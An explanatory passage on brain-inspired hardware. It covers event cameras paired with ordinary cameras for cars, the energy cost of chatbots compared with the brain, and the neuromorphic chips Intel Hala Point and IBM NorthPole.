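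Engineers designed event cameras to emphasize change, as the retina does. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal only when its brightness has changed by a set proportion, so a still scene produces almost no data. In 2024 Daniel Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary 20-frame-a-second camera for use in cars. The ordinary camera supplied the detail of still objects, which an event camera largely misses. The system could respond to other road users as quickly as a 5,000-frame-a-second camera, while producing only about as much data as a 45-frame-a-second one.

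According to The Transmitter, a conversation with a chatbot takes at least 100 times as much power as a whole brain, although that figure is for an array of chips that can serve many users at once. Neuromorphic chips imitate the ways the brain saves energy, such as having few neurons active at once, but engineers don't yet fully understand how to build networks that compute with so few spikes.

Current chips are still far from matching the brain's energy efficiency. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws up to 2,600 watts. The brain has about 75 times as many neurons and uses 20 watts, though Hala Point's neurons are simpler and can run faster.

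IBM's NorthPole chip, described in 2023, copies the brain more selectively. It keeps memory next to the circuits that use it, as synapses do, but doesn't use spikes. Running a standard image classifier, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with similar manufacturing technology. The network has to fit in the chip's own memory, so larger models need several chips.
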